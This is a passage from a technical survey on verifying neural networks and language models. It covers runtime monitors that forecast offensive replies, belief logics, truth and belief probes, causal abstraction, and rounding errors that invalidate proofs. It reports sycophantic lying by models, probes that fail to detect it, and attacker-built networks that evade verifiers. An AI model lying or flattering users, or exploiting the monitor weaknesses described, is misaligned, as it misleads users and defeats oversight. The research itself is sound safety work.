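| Margin ℓ | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value V | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The value is negative at the first token, two tokens before the failure. States with a value of zero or less make up the backward reachable tube.

Calculating V this way requires the rest of the reply, which a monitor doesn't have. Karnik and Bansal therefore train a small network to estimate V from z alone, using recorded replies. One version learns from a slightly modified form of the formula above, and a simpler version learns only whether the complete reply is offensive. Kapoor and colleagues also work backwards, but they calculate exact values within their tree and average over the branches instead of taking a minimum.

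For Llama-2-7B, the formula-based version caught 98.5 per cent of offensive replies but also flagged 25 per cent of inoffensive ones. The simpler version caught 96 per cent and wrongly flagged 16 per cent. About 14 per cent of Llama-2-7B's replies to one set of test prompts were offensive. At that rate, the formula-based version would raise about 139 correct alarms and 215 false alarms per 1,000 replies, and would miss 2 offensive replies. Its first correct alarm came on average between the 7th and 12th token, depending on the language model. Karnik and Bansal report an average warning of 7 to 10 tokens.

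The system also uses the estimate to change replies. When V is too low, it tries random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. Among prompts that had led to offensive replies, this made 73 per cent of the replies inoffensive for Llama-2-7B and 54 per cent for Falcon-7B. The classifier that defined the training target also judged the results, so these figures may overstate the method's success. The changes can also damage the text, as in a reply with a question about how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

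### What a proof would require

A positive value of the exact function V at the start would prove that the reply never becomes offensive according to the classifier. A positive learned estimate doesn't prove this, as the missed failures show. Failure isn't certain when the estimate is negative, since a quarter of the inoffensive replies had negative estimates.

An estimate could still serve as a proof if it met two conditions in every state the model can reach:

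V(z) ≤ ℓ(z) and V(z) ≤ V(z′), where z′ is the next state.

The value would then never fall during a reply. If it started above zero, both it and the margin would stay above zero, which makes "V is positive" an inductive invariant. Training makes such conditions hold only approximately, and only on recorded replies. To prove them, a verifier would have to bound the language model's next step for every reachable state, which network verifiers already cannot do for models of this size.

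Choosing z is also difficult because the next step depends partly on what the model has stored about earlier tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never produce the same state, which suggests that z identifies the whole text in principle. But a learned function usually gives similar values to nearby states, even if the texts that produced them continue differently.

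Safety filters for robots can involve even more approximation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters in which the failure classifier, the value function and the model that predicts the robot's next observation are all learned. Karnik and Bansal don't need to approximate the next state, because the real language model generates it.

### Why merging fails at scale

If a recurrent network's hidden state consists of D numbers of k bits each, it can take at most 2^(kD) values, as Bergsträßer and colleagues note. The network is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton, but with 100 numbers of 16 bits each, that automaton could have up to about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹ states. The number of states that behave differently can be far smaller. Weiss and colleagues' experiments produced ten-state automata for networks that had learned languages needing only ten states.

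Ordinary text requires many more groups. Suppose a chatbot must never repeat a customer's ten-digit account number. If texts with different account numbers share a group, the merged model can't distinguish a violation from a harmless string of digits. Keeping them apart takes 10¹⁰ groups for one account number and 10²⁰ for two.

A transformer's state also grows with the text. To produce the next token, it uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Llama-2-7B stores 262,144 of these numbers per token, or about 262 million after 1,000 tokens, while Karnik and Bansal's z has 4,096. Converting a transformer into an automaton can be even harder than converting a recurrent network, because of the doubly exponential growth described in the previous section.

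Merging states that are only approximately alike introduces errors that can add up. Under greedy decoding, a tiny difference in activations can change which token has the highest score, after which the two texts may have little in common. Under sampling, suppose the probability that the merged chain assigns to any set of next groups is always within ε of the real one. The error in a reachability probability after n steps is then at most nε. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 over 500 tokens, ε must be at most 0.0001. The condition must hold for every reachable state in each group, and none of the clustering studies establishes it for any useful value of ε.

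Recorded text covers only a small part of what a language model can do. If a transition has a probability of one in 100,000, a chain built from 10,000 visits to a group has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The chain then gives the transition a probability of zero, although it can occur under plain sampling. Fine grids make this worse. Song and colleagues' best setting for detecting manipulated inputs to Alpaca-7B used a grid of more than ten billion cells, while the dataset contained only 11,484 examples, so nearly all the cells were empty.

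Clustering hides this problem because no cluster is empty. K-means, which several of these studies use, assigns every new state to the nearest cluster, however far away it is. An attacker's strange prompt would therefore get the transition probabilities of the closest ordinary text.

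## Reaching a belief

Whether a system can come to believe X is also a reachability question. The target is the set of states in which the system believes X, so a checker needs a labelling function that identifies those states. For programs that store their beliefs as sentences, the function only has to search memory for the sentence that states X. A language model doesn't store a list of its beliefs, so someone has to choose the labelling function, and the answer depends on that choice.

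### Beliefs as sentences in memory

Jago's *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* describes a shop's program with two rules. A customer who has spent more than 1,000 is a premium customer, and a premium customer gets 10 per cent off any product. The program starts with the facts that Jones has spent more than 1,000 and that the iBook and the sunglasses are products. In each cycle it applies one rule and adds one sentence to its memory. In the first cycle it concludes that Jones is a premium customer. In the second it derives a discount for Jones on either the iBook or the sunglasses, and in the third it derives the other discount. The belief that Jones gets a discount on the iBook is therefore reachable in two cycles and unavoidable in three.

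Traditional logics of belief skip these steps by treating an agent as believing everything that follows from its beliefs, so the program would believe in both discounts from the start. These logics can't express what an agent can work out with limited time and memory. *Verifying space and time requirements for resource-bounded agents* (Alechina, Bertoli and colleagues, 2007) instead encodes the agent as a transition system and checks whether it can reach a state in which it believes the conclusion.

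*Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2008) extends this approach to several agents that exchange messages, using a logic called BMCL. Each agent has its own premises and a fixed number of memory cells, each holding one sentence. At each step, an agent can read a premise into memory, derive a new sentence from two already there, copy a sentence from another agent, or do nothing. If its memory is full, the new sentence overwrites an old one. At any moment, an agent believes exactly the sentences in its memory.

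The resource bounds are axioms of the logic. Under one axiom, an agent with two cells believes at most two different sentences at once. Another limits how many sentences the agent may copy during a run.

### A derivation that needs three cells

In the main example, the agents have a single rule of inference, called resolution. From "p or q" and "not p or q" it derives "q", because p is either true or false and q follows in both cases. An agent starts with four premises:

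- p or q
- not p or q
- p or not q
- not p or not q

No choice of values for p and q makes all four true. The question is whether the agent can discover this, which it does when it derives a contradiction from two opposite sentences such as "q" and "not q". With three memory cells it can:

| Step | Action | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | (empty) |
| 2 | read | p or q |
| 3 | read | p or q; not p or q |
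| 4 | infer | p or q; **q** |
| 5 | read | q; p or not q |
| 6 | read | q; p or not q; not p or not q |
| 7 | infer | q; **not q**; not p or not q |
| 8 | infer | **contradiction**; not q; not p or not q |

The agent can't complete the derivation with only two cells. Before the last step, the cells would have to hold a pair of opposite sentences, say "q" and "not q". Neither is a premise, so the agent must have derived both. Suppose it derived "not q" last. The two sentences it used filled both cells, and the result overwrote one of them, so the other must have been "q". But when resolution uses "q", it removes "not q" from the other sentence, so the result can't be "not q". The same argument applies if "q" came last, or if the pair is "p" and "not p".

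Nobody has to find such arguments by hand. Alechina and colleagues encoded the agents for an existing model checker, Mocha. If an agent can derive the contradiction, Mocha returns the derivation as a witness. For one agent, it found that three cells and eight steps are the minimum, and that a fourth cell doesn't shorten the derivation. With two agents, more combinations are possible:

| Agents | Cells | Copies allowed | Steps |
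|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | none | 8 |
| Two | 2 and 2 | none | impossible |
| Two | 2 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 6 |
| Two | 3 and 3 | none | 8 |
| Two | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9 |
| Two, with two premises each | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 7 |

In the six-step solution, one agent derives "q" while the other derives "not q", and a single message then gives one agent both. In the nine-step solution, the agent with one cell can't infer anything, because resolution needs two sentences. It stores "q" while the other agent derives "not q". The other agent then copies "q" back.

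With three variables and all eight premises of this kind, one agent needs four cells and 16 steps. Two agents, with two cells each, need 13 steps and four messages.

More memory can also save time. In another example from Alechina and colleagues, an agent with three memory cells needs 17 steps because it has to derive the same intermediate result twice. A fourth cell lets it keep that result and saves three steps.

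Albore, Alechina and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Checking Memory Requirements of Resource-Bounded Reasoners*, had earlier studied how much memory a single reasoner needs, including for backtracking. They treated the search for a proof as a planning problem. The actions are inferences and choices about what to overwrite, and a planning program searches for a plan that always ends with the conclusion in memory. Their experiments showed that the memory requirement is closely tied to the length of the proof and can be hard to predict even for simple problems. *Bounded-Resource Reasoning as (Strong or Classical) Planning* (2009), a later study, found that the strategies that save time or memory are often counterintuitive.

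These exact answers are available only for small problems. In *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Rakib (2011) concludes that a standard model checker probably can't handle problems of a reasonable size without help. One difficulty with the planning approach is that the same beliefs can be arranged in memory in many ways, and each arrangement counts as a separate state. Rakib's remedies are to describe some agents only by their outward behaviour and to tell the checker the order in which an agent applies its rules.

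### Choosing a labelling function for a network

Nothing in a language model's architecture marks some of its activations as beliefs. There are three obvious places to look for a belief: in what the model writes, in how it acts, and in what a probe reads off its activations. (A probe is a classifier trained to read a proposition off a network's internal activations.)

Text is the easiest to check, since the prefix is already the state and the bounds from earlier sections apply directly. But a model's statements about one question can conflict. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer. Ying and colleagues treat the answer given without the note as what the model really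 believes and the other as a lie. This convention is sensible, but a user's claim to have a doctorate is also evidence, and it may have persuaded the model.

Actions have a similar problem. If a travel assistant books the slower train, it may have the timetable wrong, or it may be trying to save money. To infer a belief from an action, we have to assume something about the agent's goals and how sensibly it pursues them. Philosophers often assume perfect rationality and then relax the assumption where necessary. Jago (2006), in *Belief and bounded rationality*, argues that relaxing it is difficult and that several proposals for doing so fail.

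Using a probe avoids interpreting behaviour, but someone still has to label its training examples. The labels usually record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If a model confidently holds a popular misconception, a perfect truth probe would classify it as false, while a perfect belief probe would classify it as believed. To train a belief probe, we would already need to know what the model believes, which we would have to infer from its words and actions.

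### How well probes transfer

A probe is useful as a labelling function only if it works on text unlike its training data, because a reachability claim covers states that nobody has examined. The figures below are AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and a score near 0 means the probe ranks almost everything backwards.

Levinstein and Herrmann found early on that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced this failure through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris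 is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0. A probe that only detected whether the city and country match would also score about 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the right layer to probe depends on the task. Truth became readable at later layers for arithmetic and statements that require counting than for simple facts. Probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check. Even an instruction to judge whether the statement is correct changed the direction the probes found.

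Some results are much better. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about geography from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the probe perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. However, the paper used only 12 facts per subject and notes that the probe may have picked up the surface structure of the answers.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much wording alone could explain by training classifiers on the words of the statements, without any activations. On most of the standard truth datasets they did little better than chance, so wording doesn't explain the published success of probes there. An exception was transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements, where the wording-only classifier got every answer wrong and a published probe for Llama-2-13B was right only 7 per cent of the time. This suggests that the probe relied on similar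 cues. The probe for Llama-2-70B was right 55 per cent of the time.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues from the training data. If correct answers were shorter than wrong ones, for example, a probe could learn to measure length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone could show whether the word was right. After training on one set of trivia questions, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covers obscure subjects. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons, though part of the gain may come from the two kinds of probe reading different tokens.

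These scores are well above chance but far too low for a proof. A probe with an AUC of 0.7 ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one 30% of the time.

The tests by Ying and colleagues are closer to the question of belief. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of statement: those true or false by definition, as fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 in two cases where one would most want to know what a model believes: when the model gave in to the user, and when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

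A probe trained on all these kinds of data at once did well on all of them, so the information was in the activations, but probes trained on narrower sets had missed it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result. Probes trained on one question set scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, although new probes trained on that set reached 0.99. Training on several sets improved transfer considerably for the instruction-tuned models. But a verifier can't collect examples of every situation in advance, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

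### Reading a belief and using it

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether Llama-3.1-8B uses what their probes found, Ying and colleagues shifted its activations along the probes' directions and measured how strongly it preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. Most directions specific to one kind of truth increased this preference, by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction, which is the best for detection, reduced it by about 7 per cent. The general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, with no separate role in producing answers. The test used only factual questions, so the general direction might do better on other tasks.

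Causal abstraction is a more demanding test of the same kind. It asks whether the network's internal steps correspond to those of a stated algorithm. Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no" to statements, and the prompt tells it either to be honest or to lie. Here are two algorithms it might follow:

- Belief: work out whether the statement is true, store the result, and reverse it if the instruction is to lie.
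- No belief: work out directly which word to say, and store the word.

Both algorithms give the same answers to every prompt, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. The experimenter can distinguish them with an interchange intervention, which takes the stored value from one run and puts it into another. Suppose the value comes from a run with a true statement and an instruction to be honest, and goes into a run with an instruction to lie. Under the belief algorithm, the stored value is "true", the instruction to lie reverses it, and the answer is "no". Under the other algorithm, the stored value is the word "yes", which becomes the answer.

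To do this in a real network, the experimenter has to choose which part of the activations represents the stored value, using an alignment map. This is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the stored value. The experimenter swaps those numbers, converts the list back into activations, and runs the rest of the network.

### When any algorithm fits

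*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any invertible function. For almost any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, some map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The network in the example would therefore pass the test both as having a belief about the statement and as only storing a word, with a different map for each.

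The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer, and that every output can be produced by some activation in each layer. The network must also solve the task and have enough layers to follow the order of the algorithm's steps. None of these assumptions is far-fetched for language models, given the earlier results on injective and surjective networks.

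Under these assumptions, the activations identify the input, so the map can compute anything the algorithm would have computed from that input, including whether the statement is true. After the swap, the map can return activations that lead the network to the answer the algorithm requires. The map does all the reasoning, and the network only has to preserve the input in its activations and produce the word.

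The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm stores which of two patterns the order of the names follows and uses this to pick the name. A flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly to a language model with 410 million parameters at every stage of the model's training, including the start, when the weights were random and the model couldn't do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained.

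Training doesn't always find a map. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the flexible map failed to match one of three algorithms, apparently because the map was too small.

### Limits on the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, though the test would then miss any variable that a model uses but represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction, reporting that nobody had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model. But small networks trained on artificial tasks do have non-linear representations. In the trivia experiments, Bhandari and colleagues also usually read correctness better with non-linear probes than with linear ones, though this doesn't show that the models use the extra information.

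Linear maps can also have this problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can link causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable in question. In one case, the grammatical number of a verb appeared to depend on the subject's gender. A map limited to rotations was less prone to this but failed on harder tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how far its linear maps can stretch the activations. Even with these restrictions, more than one alignment can fit the same network and algorithm.

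Another reply is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a different set for testing, the flexible map no longer worked, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. A similar check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it fits the random network just as well, its fit to the trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

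These checks can expose a bad map, but they don't determine how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result more convincing because it improves as the model learns the task, but they say they can't formally justify this intuition. They recommend deciding case by case. For a belief claim, it is probably most important to fix the family of maps before looking at the results, since anyone free to keep enlarging it can eventually confirm either algorithm.

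### Unknown reasoning strategies

Even when beliefs are sentences in memory, an outside observer may be unable to work out what an agent believes. The shop's program never forgets anything, so after three cycles it holds both discount beliefs, whichever it derived first. Jago proves more generally that two lines of reasoning starting from the same beliefs can always continue until they agree.

With limited memory this is no longer true. Suppose the program has room for only one discount, so each new one overwrites the other. The rule for the missing discount then applies again, and the program alternates between the two forever. An observer who knows every rule, every fact and the size of the memory, but not which discount came first, can still be wrong at every step about which one the program holds.

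Two of BMCL's designers proved in 2010 that the problem is general. When agents with limited time and memory ascribe beliefs to each other, their ascriptions are not guaranteed to be correct, even in the limit. If an agent knows the other's reasoning strategy, its ascriptions do become correct in the limit.

The theorem is about agents with explicit beliefs, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks. Someone who has a language model's weights, its decoding rule and the full prefix can run the model and inspect its activations. A customer who sees only the replies is closer to the observer in the example, and also has no agreed definition of what counts as a belief.

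### What a checkable claim would contain

A claim like "This chatbot can't come to believe that the user is a child" has to be made more specific before anyone can check it. For example: "For each of these 300 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, at temperature 1, the probability that this probe reads above 0.5 at the end of a reply of up to 32 tokens is at most 0.05." This version specifies the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the horizon. The probe also has to be specified by its weights, the layer and token it reads, and its threshold. It would have to be tested again after an update to the model, because the same numbers may no longer mean the same thing.

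A checker can handle this claim with the methods used for text. The prefix determines the activations, so the probe is a labelling function like any other. The forward pass that computes the next-token probabilities also computes the activations the probe needs. BEAVER's two-sided bounds would then apply to the probe's reading.

Getting from the reading to the belief takes an extra term:

P(belief) ≤ P(probe fires) + P(belief is present but the probe doesn't fire).

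Suppose a checker proves that the first term on the right is at most 0.05, and tests suggest that the second is about 0.02. The total is about 0.07, but only the 0.05 is proven. The 0.02 depends on the test data and on the testers' standard for deciding when the belief was present. If the prompts in use resemble the sycophancy cases, where truth probes did little better than guessing, the second term could be much larger than the first.

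A claim that the belief also affects what the model does needs evidence from interventions, with the permitted maps fixed in advance and tested on new data. A claim about every prompt is harder still to support, because a search for prompts that trigger the probe may find some that do so without producing the belief. A search for prompts that produce the belief without triggering the probe needs another way to recognise the belief.

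## Rounding error in the running network

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. The computer that runs it stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication. A property proved for the exact network can therefore fail to hold for the deployed one.

### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that sets its size. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only every second whole number. The number 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of these, and the standard rule rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result,

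(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2.

Language models mostly run in shorter number formats, such as BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256 unchanged, while adding 2 at once gives 258.

Each unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum into pieces, adds them in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the hardware, the software library and the amount of work waiting, so two computers with the same weights can compute slightly different functions.

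### Wrong proofs for real programs

Jia and Rinard were the first to exploit this difference systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small image classifiers. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its label. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label and added tiny random adjustments until the running network gave a different label. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the networks, and found a counterexample to the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which uses a faster convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

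Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger box than necessary. These inputs lie at the very edge of what the verifier can prove, but nothing guarantees that the extra room is enough, especially if an attacker supplied the network. CROWN, a looser verifier that uses linear bounds, happened to do better. In one dataset, it proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images and for none of the darkened ones. But it also gave a wrong proof for a network that Jia and Rinard designed to fool it.

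### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-valued output. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever precision and order of addition its computer uses.

Many verifiers round the ends of their intervals outward to allow for their own rounding errors, but this ensures only theoretical soundness, meaning that the bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Take the sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ in double precision. From left to right, every step is exact, so the verifier's interval contains only the correct answer, 2. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time before subtracting gets 0, which is outside the interval. Running the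 verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since it would also return 2.

If the computer always adds in one known order, a verifier can follow that order at the same precision, and its interval bounds are practically sound. If the order can vary, the bounds must cover every possible order, and even ten numbers can be added in about 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues prove that obvious shortcuts, such as adding the numbers in decreasing order, don't always find the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, as is the similar problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error. They therefore expect practical soundness to take much more computation.

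To show that rounding differences can matter, researchers modified a classifier of handwritten digits. They added units whose output depends on the precision or the order of addition. When triggered, these units make the network mislabel almost every image. On one GPU with one software library, a modified network labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time.

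Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images:

| What triggers the change | Computing environments that triggered it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | those with the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

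No configuration was practically sound. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, because those methods aren't guaranteed to cover every order of addition. The hardest network didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments, so missing it had no consequences there, but another computer might add in the order that triggers the misbehavior. An attacker built all these networks, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

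### Certificates with room for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied both cases for a method that certifies a classifier using the margin, the gap between the top score and another class's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the network runs in exact arithmetic and the margin at an image is greater than Lε, no image within distance ε can get a different label.

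Murray tested an existing certifier that computes this condition exactly and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It issued false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3 found none. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors while hardly changing the accuracy. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images for one network, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the other two networks, it refuted 204 and 370.

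Murray's certifier rejects all these false certificates. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. The certifier therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and subtracts two error terms:

computed margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other image within ε. If the computed margin is 0.50, Lε = 0.42, E₁ = 0.01 and E₂ = 0.02, the margin exceeds Lε + E₁ + E₂ by 0.05, so the certificate holds.

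The error terms use a standard bound. When a computer adds n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a tiny term for extremely small numbers. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. The bound holds for any order of addition, so the certifier doesn't have to search for the worst one. (The machine-checked proof of Murray's theory fixes one order.) For a sum of 3,072 products, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 is about 0.0002 in the 32-bit format and about 3.5 in the usual 16-bit one.

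In the 32-bit format, the share of test inputs that the method certified was:

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
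| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how far the 32-bit results differed, which gives tighter error terms. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images are long lists of numbers, and the rounding errors grow with the size of the input while the permitted change stays small. The size of the network isn't the cause, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture.

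Each network first requires a calculation of at most about three minutes. The check then takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, or up to 16 with measurements. GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on three of the five image test sets. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP, among the many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certifies nothing in the 16-bit format. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which should reduce the errors considerably. Murray leaves that case to future work.

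### Quantised networks

Another solution is to change the network so that rounding can't affect the result. A quantised network restricts its weights and activations to a coarse grid, such as whole-number multiples of 1/16. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the format.

Jia and Rinard describe a version that works on ordinary floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is at most E and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ always recovers the exact value. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, the multiples are 1/256 apart, so rounding removes any error smaller than 1/512. The verifier and the running network then compute exactly the same function, so a complete verifier is also sound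 in practice.

Binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are the extreme case of quantisation, and sound and complete verifiers exist for them. But exact arithmetic doesn't reduce the number of cases a verifier may have to consider, and a proof about the quantised network doesn't cover the original network. Jia and Rinard also noted that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

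Quantisation in language models often uses floating-point formats such as FP8, which has 8 bits and still involves rounding. Some systems choose the FP8 scale from the largest number in a batch of requests, so one user's text can change the rounding in another's request.

### How other people's requests change the probabilities

The earlier sections used the prefix as the state of a language model because it determines the probabilities of the next token. On a busy server this is only approximately true. The server combines requests into batches and chooses its kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the GPU, based on the batch size. Different kernels add numbers in different orders, so the probabilities also depend on the other requests on the server. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that varying load is the main reason almost all language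 model services give varying results.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on next-token probabilities by running the same prompts 50 times alongside different requests, using four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For about 90 per cent of the probabilities, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01 per cent, but for roughly 1 per cent the difference reached 5 per cent. The variation grew with batch size and was similar on four types of GPU. It was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

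This pattern follows from the softmax function. With only two possible tokens, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. For d = 0.1, this is 0.025 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.001. As a share of the original probability, however, the change is 5 per cent at p = 0.5 and 10 per cent at p = 0.001. Rounding can therefore matter when estimating the probability of very rare replies.

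Greedy decoding can turn a tiny numerical change into a completely different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent under one setup, but under another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. The gap between the two words' logits, the scores from which the probabilities are computed, had moved by about 0.125. That is the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step could account for the change.

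Across the 12 setups, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format. With so few problems, each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in the 32-bit format. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits but computing in 32, which makes differences much rarer but does not rule them out.

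Server load alone can change many replies. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 maths problems to a 30-billion-parameter model at three levels of load, using greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent.

### Deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab also published kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs with these kernels gave identical outputs. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes based on this idea, but Xin and colleagues found that these modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token. Their own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time because it keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few batch-dependent values that determine which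 kernel runs.

*LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a fixed order of addition, and rolls back if they differ. A server can therefore apply the slower procedure only to requests that need it. With ordinary batch-invariant kernels, a single such request cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 per cent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system designed for determinism from the start, with batch-invariant kernels for both training and use. Its developers call the overhead minimal.

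Somebody has to check that a kernel's results don't depend on the batch. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels from projects in which AI agents write GPU code, and found that the results of 19 did.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define the goal more broadly, as a deterministic system in which two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position. Differences can come from batch size, but also from a server reading a long prompt in several pieces or reusing stored keys and values from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. Three passed every test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but all four produced some differences in every kind of test, including batch size, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma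 model.

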